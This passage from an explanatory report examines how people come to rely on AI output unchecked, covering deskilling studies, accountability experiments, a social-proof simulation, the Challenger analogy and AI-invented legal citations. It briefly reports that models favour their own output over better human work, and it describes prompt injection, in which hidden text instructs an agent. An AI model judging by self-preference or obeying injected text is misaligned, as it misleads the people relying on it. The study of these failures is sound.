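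The best-known evidence from professional work concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. The doctors performed all of them without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

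The researchers did not randomly assign patients or doctors in this study, so the drop need not mean that doctors lost skill. If the centres tended to use AI on the patients most likely to have growths, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer growths. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings.

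A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth. The Polish study counted adenomas, and the Norwegian trial counted polyps of at least five millimetres.

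| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | – | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. But the trial cannot rule out a sizeable loss, such as a fall from 28 percent to roughly 23 percent among experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also made no measurable difference to these doctors while they were using it. They may not have relied on it much, and people are unlikely to lose a skill they keep using. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a letter about a different colonoscopy study, also interpreted that study's results as reassuring.

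Together, the two colonoscopy studies leave the question open for experienced doctors. The risk may be greater for people who never acquire the skill. If the contracts manager retires, the analyst may take over the reviews after years of having the AI read every clause for her. None of these studies followed anyone for that long.

### Who answers for the check

People may also check less when they don't expect to answer for the result. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz report six experiments with 1,370 participants and name a lack of accountability for checking as the main driver of complacency. They use "complacency" to mean a deliberate failure to check AI output, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

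In the first experiment, about 200 people played employees of a marketing agency and decided whether to accept four AI-written social media posts. Two contained errors that anyone could find by comparing the posts with the client's instructions, such as a claim that a shop was open around the clock. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that they only had to do basic checks and that no manager would look at the posts.

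People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and more complacent people were more likely to accept the two wrong posts but not the two correct ones. An experiment with 160 retail workers and another about a car dealership's promotional email gave similar results. In the email experiment, feeling less accountable was linked to complacency but not to a general belief that the AI knew best. A company could therefore have a complacent reviewer who does not particularly trust the AI.

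The claim about the main driver goes too far, though. The analysis used how accountable people said they felt, which can vary for reasons other than the instructions they received. In the first three experiments, that feeling explained at most about 15 percent of the variation in complacency. Once the analysis controlled for complacency, accountability had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted errors. The evidence therefore depends on people's reports of their own complacency. Participants who read that basic checks were enough may also have simply followed instructions.

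Responsibility for checking can become unclear without anyone intending it. The analyst may assume that the manager will catch any mistake, while the manager assumes that the analyst has already checked. Suppose each would catch 50 percent of errors alone. If both stayed that careful and their misses were independent, they would catch 75 percent together. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 30 percent, together they catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 percent, so the company pays for two reviews but catches barely more errors than one careful reviewer would. In a later experiment, Le and Kunz found that complacency made people less willing to check AI output, and that this effect was stronger when their tasks depended on other people's work.

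### Deadlines and competing work

A deadline raises the cost of checking. In the earlier example, checking the easy clause cost 60 and saved an average of 80. If the forecast is due in an hour and delaying other work raises the cost to 100, the check costs more than it saves. Skipping it may be right for that clause, but a company that is always short of time will do very few checks.

Direct evidence that deadlines weaken review is limited. In one experiment, Le and Kunz asked 279 people to process a customer's refund request using an AI report that failed to mention a missing charger. Some participants read that they also had several urgent tasks, and some got a more detailed refund procedure. Feeling unaccountable was clearly linked to complacency only among people who had both the urgent tasks and the detailed procedure. A heavy workload made no measurable difference on its own.

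These people had no other tasks and only imagined being busy, and the result for the combination was only just statistically significant. Shaw and Nave imposed a real time limit in their puzzle experiments, which made people less accurate but no more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong advice. A rushed reviewer will probably miss more errors because careful reading takes time, but it is much less clear that rushing makes them trust the AI more.

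### Using AI to check AI

Having a second AI system check the first is an obvious response when people can't read everything and lose concentration. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey by the research company GWI that found British business leaders doing this. In the same survey, 56 percent said they had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. These self-reports do not show whether the second AI would have helped.

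On a well-defined task, an AI checker can do much better than a person. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, compared with the testers' 13.6 percent. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point, to 89.6 percent. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often either would have blocked safe ones. But it is strong evidence against keeping a person in charge of such requests merely because a person seems safer.

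Judging open-ended work is different because the checker has no clear standard. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. If the analyst asks an AI to choose between its own memo on renegotiating the contract and the lawyer's, a similar preference could lead her to discard the lawyer's memo even if it is better.

A second AI is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first AI misreads 15 percent of hard clauses, and the second catches 80 percent of those errors without ever rejecting a right answer. About 3 percent of the answers that pass will be wrong. Now suppose that half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, and the second catches none of these. It still catches 80 percent of the rest, or 40 percent of all the errors, so nearly 10 percent of the answers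 that pass will be wrong. In both cases, the analyst would see the two systems agree.

### What the law asks of human reviewers

Laws on AI often rely on human review despite these weaknesses. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, the people overseeing these systems must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias and over-reliance, step in when needed, and disregard, override or reverse the output. A tool that reads supply contracts would probably not count as high-risk.

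These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a law amending the Act has postponed them. They will now apply to high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will apply to AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The delay is meant to allow time to prepare technical standards and other support.

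A company can give a reviewer the power to override an AI much more easily than it can make sure the reviewer notices when to use it. The experiments on catch rates show that people with that power often don't notice. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these barely address whether a person can realistically meet them at every decision.

The scholar Ben Green has argued that duties of human oversight can give false assurance. Suppose, for example, that the contracts manager's company wants an AI that misreads no more than 5 percent of hard clauses. It adopts one that misreads 15 percent only because the manager will review every answer. If the manager catches a third of the errors, 10 percent of the clauses are still wrong. The company has adopted a tool that it should have rejected, and the manager may take the blame for errors that few people in that job would have caught.

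This is a good argument against treating a reviewer's presence as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that the duty is useless. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors still prevents some harm if the company would have used the AI anyway. Someone wrongly refused a job can also appeal to a reviewer who has the power to reverse the decision, even if that reviewer missed the error the first time. And because Article 14 requires particular abilities, a regulator could ask a company for evidence that its reviewers have them, such as a measured catch rate rather than a record that someone approved every answer.

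## A model of how unchecked use spreads through a group

The analyst also sees how her colleagues use AI. If they paste its answers straight into their forecasts, she may conclude that checking is unnecessary and do less of it, so the next person sees even less checking. A whole department could end up checking less than any of its members would have chosen to alone. The case for this mechanism is mostly theoretical, and Biswas has worked it out in detail in a computer simulation.

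### Copying people who may know something

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows how sensible people can copy one another into a mistake. In its example, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being better, and each person also has a private hint, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person's hint cancels out the first person's, so she relies on the 51 percent and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A, although their hints taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

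Unchecked use can spread through an informational cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines this as a situation where people do best to follow those before them regardless of their own information. Suppose analysts decide in turn whether an AI system is safe to use unchecked, and each sees what the earlier ones decided. The system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each analyst's own impression is right 70 percent of the time. By the paper's formula, a large group would settle on the wrong conclusion about 25 percent of the time. If 25 analysts voted on their own impressions instead, the majority would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

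A cascade like this is fragile because it depends on what the first few people knew. One published test of the system's accuracy could reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with a simple preference for conforming, which becomes harder to dislodge the longer it lasts.

Social proof, or taking other people's behaviour as evidence that it is acceptable, can involve either process. The analyst may infer that her colleagues have found the AI reliable, or she may feel awkward being the only one who still opens the appendix. Biswas's version is closer to the second, because it makes unchecked use more attractive without changing what anyone believes about the AI.

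### Three options and what each is worth

Biswas simulated 400 users who each face 100 tasks. A user can solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer. A right answer earns one point, a partly right answer half a point and a wrong answer nothing.

Let R, H and W be the user's own estimates of the chances that the AI's answer is right, half right or wrong. Let b be the chance that the user can solve the task alone, e the chance that a check exposes a wrong answer, and m the chance that it completes a half-right one. The three options are then worth

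solve alone: b − (cost of solving)

accept unchecked: R + ½H − (cost of using the AI)

verify: R + ½(1 + m)H + e × b × W − (cost of using the AI) − (cost of checking).

The term e × b × W is there because a user who discovers that an answer is wrong still has to solve the task alone, and may fail. Subtracting the second line from the third shows that verifying beats accepting when

½ × m × H + e × b × W > cost of checking.

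This is the earlier rule for when checking pays, with an extra term for half-right answers.

Suppose the analyst thinks the AI's answer has a 50 percent chance of being right, a 20 percent chance of being half right and a 30 percent chance of being wrong. She could solve the task alone half the time. Her checks expose 60 percent of wrong answers and complete 50 percent of half-right ones, and each check subtracts 0.10 points. Leaving out the deduction for using the AI, which is the same either way, accepting the answer is worth 0.60 points and verifying it is worth 0.64.

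Simulated users usually pick the best option, but not always. A number called θ, which is 10 in most of the simulations, sets how consistently they do so. If we ignore the option of working alone, an advantage of 0.04 for checking leads the analyst to check about 60 percent of the time.

After each task, users update their beliefs about the AI. Checking an answer gives them strong, accurate evidence, while accepting it unchecked gives weaker evidence that is biased in the AI's favour. Users also learn from the people they are connected to, whom Biswas calls neighbours.

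Social proof enters as one extra term. The value of accepting unchecked rises by

s × π,

where π is the share of neighbours who used the AI unchecked on the previous task, with more influential neighbours counting for more, and s is the strength of social proof. If s is 0.3 and half of the analyst's neighbours skipped the check, accepting gains 0.15 points and is now worth 0.75. She then checks only about 25 percent of the time, although her opinion of the AI is the same as before. The effect is the same as if a check had become two and a half times as expensive. Her neighbours now see one more person who usually doesn't check, which raises π for them.

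### Why sharing experience does not raise over-reliance

Before adding social proof, Biswas tested whether being connected to others is enough by itself to make people over-rely on AI. The over-reliance score is the average number of points lost per task by accepting unchecked answers. For users with no neighbours, it ranged from 0.03 with a good AI on easy tasks to 0.28 with a poor AI on hard ones. Most of the later results concern a poor AI on hard tasks.

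When users could learn from their neighbours' results, their trust in the AI became much more alike, but the over-reliance score stayed at 0.30 or 0.31. This held whether connections were random or concentrated on a few people, and whether or not users counted evidence twice when it reached them by two routes.

A group can move towards agreement without changing its average trust in the AI. For example, if three colleagues have trust levels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and each moves halfway towards the average of 0.6, they end up at 0.75, 0.6 and 0.45. The spread halves but the average stays the same. If they all instead move halfway towards the most trusting colleague, they end up at 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, and the average rises to 0.75. If they move halfway towards the most sceptical colleague, it falls to 0.45. Influential people therefore shift the average when their trust is unusually high or low.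 If influence is unrelated to trust, these shifts cancel out on average.

When users in the simulation learned from one another's results, even very trusting people at the centre of the network had little effect, because the results kept reflecting how good the AI actually was. The best-connected users mattered more when people adopted one another's opinions. The group's trust settled at 0.549 instead of 0.530 if the best-connected users started out especially trusting, and at 0.455 if they started out especially wary. Wary ones also lowered the over-reliance score from 0.299 to 0.272. They changed behaviour more because they moved people from accepting the AI's advice to checking it, while trusting ones mostly influenced people who were already accepting it.

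The result also assumes that neighbours face similar tasks, which may not be true in an office. If most of the analyst's colleagues handle easy clauses, their honest reports of good results would make her trust the AI too much on hard ones.

### What social proof adds

As the social proof parameter s rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of tasks on which users checked fell from 29 percent to 0.2 percent, and the over-reliance score rose from 0.30 to 0.52. Random networks and networks with a few central people gave almost identical results. The AI and the users were no worse at the start than they were without social proof, so the rise in over-reliance came entirely from how users responded to one another.

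The score of 0.52 also implies that the simulated AI was poor. If users lost at least 0.52 points for every answer they accepted, the AI earned at most 0.48 points per answer. With an AI that earned 0.95 points on average, a group that accepted every answer would lose only 0.05 points per task, and might save more than that by not checking. Social proof can therefore end checking in a group without doing much harm, if the AI is good enough.

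### When a group could tip

Biswas also analysed a simplified version with only two options, using the AI unchecked or being careful. Let u be the share of people who use it unchecked, and k the net advantage of being careful before social proof. The group is in balance when

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ × (s × u − k))),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The right-hand side is the share of people who would choose unchecked use after seeing that a share u of the others do so.

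Two stable states are possible only if θ × s is greater than 4. At its steepest, this curve rises by θ × s / 4 percentage points for each point that u rises. If that slope is less than one, each round of copying is smaller than the last and the process dies out, but if the slope is more than one, each round can be larger than the last.

With θ at 10 and s at 0.6, θ × s is 6, so each extra point of unchecked use can lead to 1.5 more. But the group still has two stable states only for certain values of k. The limits lie where the curve rises by exactly one point per point, at

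u = ½ × (1 ± √(1 − 4/6)) ≈ 0.21 and 0.79.

Putting these two values into

k = s × u − (1/θ) × ln(u / (1 − u))

gives about 0.26 and 0.34. The table shows what happens inside and outside that range.

| Net advantage of being careful (k) | Share using the AI unchecked once the group settles |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 98% |
| 0.30 | 7% or 93% |
| 0.40 | 2% |

When k is 0.30, the share of the group that ends up using the AI unchecked depends on the share that starts out doing so. If 45 percent start out using it unchecked, the share falls to 7 percent, and if 55 percent do, it rises to 93 percent. Two departments with the same AI, the same work and equally careful staff could therefore end up with opposite habits. A department where unchecked use had taken hold would also keep the habit if the conditions that led to it improved only slightly.

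In the full simulation, by contrast, checking declined gradually as s rose. Groups ended up in the same place whether they started with high or low trust, even when Biswas made users three times as decisive. The simulated users differ in skill and trust, so they don't all stop checking at once. Biswas therefore expects unchecked use to build up slowly in real groups, which would make it harder to notice. If the full simulation is the better guide, unchecked use should also be easier to reverse.

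Unchecked use can still rise a lot when the change is gradual. With s at 0.3, θ × s is only 3, so the simplified group can't tip. But each extra point of unchecked use can lead to another 0.75 points, then 0.56 and so on, for a total of four points including the first. In the full simulation, social proof of that strength cut checking to 4 percent.

### The simulated remedies

Biswas then tried three remedies on a group with a poor AI, hard tasks and s at 0.3. The first made checking visible, so that seeing neighbours check encouraged checking, just as seeing them skip it encouraged skipping. The second weakened social proof by reducing s to 60 percent of its value, as a company might do by not displaying how many colleagues had accepted an answer. The third cut the effort of checking by three-quarters.

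| Remedy | Tasks on which users checked | Over-reliance score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Visible checking | 100% | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Damped social proof | 17% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Cheaper checking | 12% | – | 0.24 |

Biswas concludes that changing what users see others do works better than making checking easier. The simulation supports this less firmly than the table suggests, because the remedies differed greatly in strength. Making checking visible could add up to one point to the value of a check, which is as much as a right answer is worth and more than three times the influence of social proof. Damping social proof reduced its influence by at most 0.12 points, and making checking easier saved an average of about 0.11 points on hard tasks. These two remedies were nearly the same size and had similar effects. At weaker settings, making checking visible also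 brought only a partial recovery.

The rise in regret when checking becomes easier is also misleading. Regret measures how far users fall short of the best choice open to them, and easier checking improves that choice. Users who still don't check then fall further short, even if the group as a whole does better than before. In a separate analysis with a poor AI and hard tasks, the effort needed to check influenced over-reliance more than any other factor Biswas tested.

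Checking everything was close to the best policy here because the AI was so poor. With an AI that is almost always right, the same social pressure could lead people to spend hours on checks that are not worth the time.

### What the simulation takes for granted

Biswas chose the model's parameters instead of measuring them, and the most important one is s. The simulation shows that checking would collapse if other people's behaviour had this much influence, but it can't show that people are influenced this much. With s at 0.6, seeing everyone skip the check counts for more than half as much as getting the answer right, which seems like a lot when something important depends on the answer.

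Users in the simulation can also see whether their neighbours checked. In an office, the analyst sees a colleague's finished forecast, which looks the same whether or not the colleague read the appendix. She is therefore influenced by the share of colleagues she believes skipped the check, which she may misjudge. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that researchers suggest students may overestimate how many of their peers use AI because they hear about it and see it on screens so often. If workers similarly overestimate how many colleagues skip the check, social proof could spread a habit that few people had at first.

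In the model, the AI's quality stays fixed. Real systems improve, and a group that stops checking an improving system may be adjusting correctly. But quality could also fall when users stop checking. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models users and developers adapting to each other, argues that users need easy ways to monitor AI so that developers have a reason to make it trustworthy. Otherwise, companies can shift more and more of the risk onto users.

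People in a group might also stop checking without copying each other. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. For example, the analyst might skip a check that is worth more to her employer than to her, even if she had no idea what her colleagues did. Hila proposes that institutions set standards that bind individual users. Hiding other people's behaviour would not help in this case.

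### Data that could test it

A direct test would randomly assign teams to see how often their colleagues checked AI answers, how often they accepted them unchecked, or neither, then record every check for several months to estimate s. Existing studies cover only parts of this design.

The best field data are about who starts using an AI tool. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers who could use Copilot CLI, a coding tool from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. An engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216 percent higher if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had used it in the previous two weeks than if none had. That would raise a 5 percent chance to about 14 percent. The researchers acknowledge that similar engineers tend to work together,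 so some of this difference may not be due to influence. An engineer who tries a tool because a colleague uses it may also still check everything it produces.

An experiment with parents comes closer to the s × π term, because other people's behaviour changed choices without much changing beliefs. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager. The amount rose by more than 60 percent as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20 to 80 percent. Follow-up experiments found little change in how good parents thought the AI was. Parents were also told about a study in which students with unrestricted AI access later scored nearly 20 percent lower when they worked without it. This made them more pessimistic about AI, but not less willing to pay. If unchecked use spreads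 in the same way, publishing the AI's error rate may not stop it. However, these parents feared that their children would fall behind, and the analyst would have a similar fear only if colleagues who skip checks finish more work and get the credit.

Only one of these studies recorded whether users checked the AI's output. Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Deliberate in Teams*, surveyed 96 students on a data analytics course after three individual assignments and three team assignments. Among students who used AI, the share who reported not checking its output at all rose from 3.7 percent on individual work to 8.1 percent on team work. The share who ran tests on it fell from 59.5 to 20.5 percent.

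The direction of that change in checking is more certain than its size. The paper's statistic for the overall change is too small for such a steep drop, so the researchers may have calculated the two percentages on different bases. About half of the team cases with no checking came from the first team assignment, which involved no coding. The students also used AI less in teams. Nizamani and colleagues suggest that each student may have expected a teammate to catch the errors. This could happen without anyone seeing a teammate skip a check, so the study does not test social proof.

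Being watched can also make people rely on AI less. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator's ratings would help decide who got better-paid work. When the evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer, they switched in 26.2 percent of cases instead of 30.5, which lowered their accuracy from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. They feared that heavy reliance would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. In Biswas's model, by contrast, visible reliance encourages more reliance, but the simulated users are responding to their peers instead of an evaluator.

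The relative strength of these effects may depend on what people see as normal. In *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025), participants imagined being a new consultant whose report had disappointed a client. They felt more regret if they had asked an AI for help than if they had asked a senior analyst, but the difference was smaller when using AI was the usual practice in the firm. If people expect to feel this way, asking the AI becomes safer for them once everyone does it, however good or bad its advice is.

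In the survey *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), respondents expected colleagues to read and verify AI-supported work before sharing it. One asked, "If they didn't take the time to read it, why should I?" This norm would counter social proof, at least where colleagues can tell that someone skipped the check. But about 9 percent of respondents said that AI output should be checked but did not specify who should check it or how much checking was enough, so a department could agree on the norm and still check very little.

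## How organisations come to accept unreliable tools

An organisation can accept an unreliable tool even after people have noticed its errors. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which examines why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 despite a fault that its engineers had known about for years. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

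### From a warning sign to a new baseline

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The designers assumed that the gas would not damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers inspected a recovered booster and found a damaged ring. They accepted this warning sign because they thought they knew the cause, tests suggested that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and each joint had a second ring as a backup. NASA kept flying, and at first no disaster followed. When damage recurred, engineers treated some damage as normal and compared it with the damage on earlier flights instead of with the design, which allowed none.

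The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the forecast cold. According to the U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm*, they were overruled because of schedule pressure and a history of seemingly successful launches. Vaughan did not think that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. NASA staff had reported the damage, discussed it in formal reviews and recorded it as an acceptable risk. People inside an organisation stop seeing their behaviour as deviant "despite the fact that they far exceed their own rules", although outsiders still see it, Vaughan says in a passage quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016).

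The successful launches were weak evidence of safety. *Challenger* was on the 25th shuttle mission, and if every flight had a 3 percent chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 48 percent of the time. The earlier launches were also in warmer weather, so they were even weaker evidence about this one. The analyst's company would make a similar mistake if it relied on the AI's record on easy clauses to judge its answers on hard ones.

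### The analogy with AI

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025 in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He uses "normalization of deviance" to mean a gradual, systemic over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in AI agents. His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI will read. Because of this risk, he argues, developers should treat a model's output as untrusted and put security controls between it and any action. Instead, companies let the output trigger actions directly. This usually goes well, and they relax or drop human review because "it worked last time". Temporary shortcuts become standard practice, competition rewards speed, and people eventually forget why the safeguards existed.

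Willison (2025), a software developer who had worried about the same problem, wondered whether anyone would care until an attack caused serious economic harm. Rehberger's essay gives an argument and examples, but it does not follow any organisation over time, so it can't show how often this drift happens.

The analogy fits well with how people interpret a run of good results. An AI agent's clean record may be even weaker evidence of safety than the shuttle's, because an attacker can wait until the agent controls something worth stealing.

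The comparison with NASA works less well where nobody ever set a standard. NASA's engineers had a design requirement to depart from, but many companies adopt a chatbot without deciding how many errors they will tolerate or who should check the answers. *The silent threat of AI complacency* (Wright, 2026) reports that Ethos Advisory, a firm that reviews how organisations govern AI, found that many New Zealand organisations had not defined who was accountable for AI decisions. Ethos Advisory sells these reviews, so it has an interest in finding gaps. If the analyst's company never required anyone to check the AI's answers, skipping the check breaks no rule, and there is no formal review at which someone could object. The company's old habit of having a person work through every clause may not have been a good standard either, because it could be too strict for a tool that reads clauses better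 than that person does.

NASA could also see the damage, because it recovered the boosters after each flight, and it explained that damage away. A company that uses AI on problems it cannot check may never see the errors, so it would not know there was a fault to explain. AI systems also improve quickly, and it can be right to check a better system less. NASA had no such reason to worry less about the same joint.

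### How deadlines make checking look slow

A workplace can come to expect unchecked answers without anyone deciding to stop checking. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to work through a contract clause alone. With AI, she gets an answer in five minutes and can check it in another 40. While her deadline allows an hour per clause, she can check every answer and finish early. But some colleagues skip the check and finish much earlier. Their manager notices and starts to expect a clause every 20 minutes. A checked answer now takes more than twice the time allowed, although the contracts and the AI haven't changed.

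If the AI then misreads a clause, the manager may tell the analyst to be more careful but leave the deadline and the tool in place. Copying colleagues, as in Biswas's simulation of social proof, could speed up this process, but the new deadline would discourage the analyst from checking even if she ignored them.

The evidence for this sequence is scattered across different workplaces. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites court cases in which lawyers said they had lacked the time to check AI-generated citations. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviews 23 cases in which courts sanctioned lawyers over AI errors. In many of them, judges noted that the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty was to admit using AI. That encourages honesty, but it treats the error as one lawyer's lapse, and a firm can discipline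 the lawyer while keeping the deadlines that made checking difficult.

Blaming individuals can hide errors. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting any. If an analyst expects to be blamed for every AI error she reports, she has a reason to correct an AI forecast without reporting the error. Her manager then hears about fewer errors and thinks the tool is more reliable than it is.

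### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a good test of whether people keep relying on a tool after its errors become public. Lawyers have a clear duty to cite real law, and opponents and judges can look up their citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, the lawyers at first stood by the cases and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" other professionals against similar mistakes, but two years later he called that assumption naive.

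Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), published on 23 November, gives the latest count as 2,334 cases worldwide. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

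The number of cases rose steeply in 2025. The recorded count then fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, but the figures for recent quarters are probably incomplete. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that in spring 2026 Charlotin described a plateau of about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. The first-quarter count is now 462, presumably because he has found more decisions since. If the third-quarter count grows in the same proportion, it will reach about 430 to 500, and the apparent fall since the first quarter could disappear.

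The growth rate of the whole database provides a second check. According to the software company Vaquill AI, the database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May and 2,184 on 10 October, an increase of about five a day. From 10 October until Robert's article, it grew by about 3.4 a day. This suggests a real slowdown, unless Charlotin was adding cases more slowly.

### More use, or better detection

The number of recorded cases depends on how many court filings people write with AI, how often those filings contain invented citations, and how often someone notices and a judge writes about it. If the number of AI-assisted filings triples, the share with invented citations halves, and the chance that such a filing is noticed and written about doubles, the number of recorded cases triples (3 × ½ × 2 = 3), even though each AI-assisted filing is half as likely to contain invented citations.

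AI use has clearly grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Detection has probably improved. Judges now know what to look for, and a free tool can search more than 18 million citations. Some courts also expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. The ABA Journal describes a Minneapolis court that found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not done so. Better detection would raise the count even if lawyers were no more careless, so it cannot explain a fall in it.

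Many legal citations invented by AI still go unnoticed. According to TechNewsWorld's *Law Firms Grapple With Hallucinated Legal Logic, Shadow AI*, courts do not routinely verify every citation, and opponents may lack the resources to do so. If a case settles, its citations may never be checked. In a Mississippi fee dispute described in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, both sides filed citations that AI had invented.

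Researchers could separate these explanations by drawing a random sample of filings from each quarter and looking up every citation. The result would not depend on whether an opponent or a judge had noticed anything, and it would show how common the problem is. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* counts about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Clio sells software to lawyers, and its figure is hard to interpret because many court cases involve no legal brief and the count omits undetected hallucinations.

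### Whether sanctions have helped

Courts have become stricter. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions* reports that the orders in one Oregon case came to $110,204 in penalties and the other side's legal fees. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that Oregon's Court of Appeals also introduced a fee for each infraction. In the Mississippi dispute, the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from her district for two years. But the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

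The number of cases rose as penalties grew. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. There might have been even more cases without sanctions, so this doesn't prove that they failed.

Some lawyers have cited nonexistent cases again after being caught. One promised the Alabama Supreme Court that it would not happen again, then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. Masnick (2026) reported on the website Techdirt that lawyers for an American campaign group had filed a corrected brief with more fake cases in it. These examples show that a warning is sometimes not enough, but they can't show how often warnings work, because lawyers who became more careful have no second error to record.

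Charlotin mainly credits better AI for the recent decline, but the evidence up to late 2025 was less encouraging. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent of citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or mismatched, compared with 1.23 percent for the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, and 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one error about 22 percent of the time with that version of GPT-4o, and about 74 percent of the time with GPT-5.1. The study did not cover the models of 2026, so Charlotin may well be right about them.

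If he is, lawyers may be filing fewer fabrications because the tools have improved, even though they check no more than before.

That habit is hard to defend as a sensible saving of time, because anyone can find out quickly whether a cited case exists. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, and looking each one up takes a minute. For a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour, the check costs $100. If 5 percent of such briefs contain an invention, and a court would discover half of these and impose a $5,000 fine, the check saves

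0.05 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 125 dollars

on average. It pays for itself even if the lawyer cares about nothing except the fine, and the damage to a lawyer's reputation can cost far more. These numbers are invented, but the cost of looking up a citation is low enough that many lawyers who skip it have probably misjudged the risk or not thought about it.

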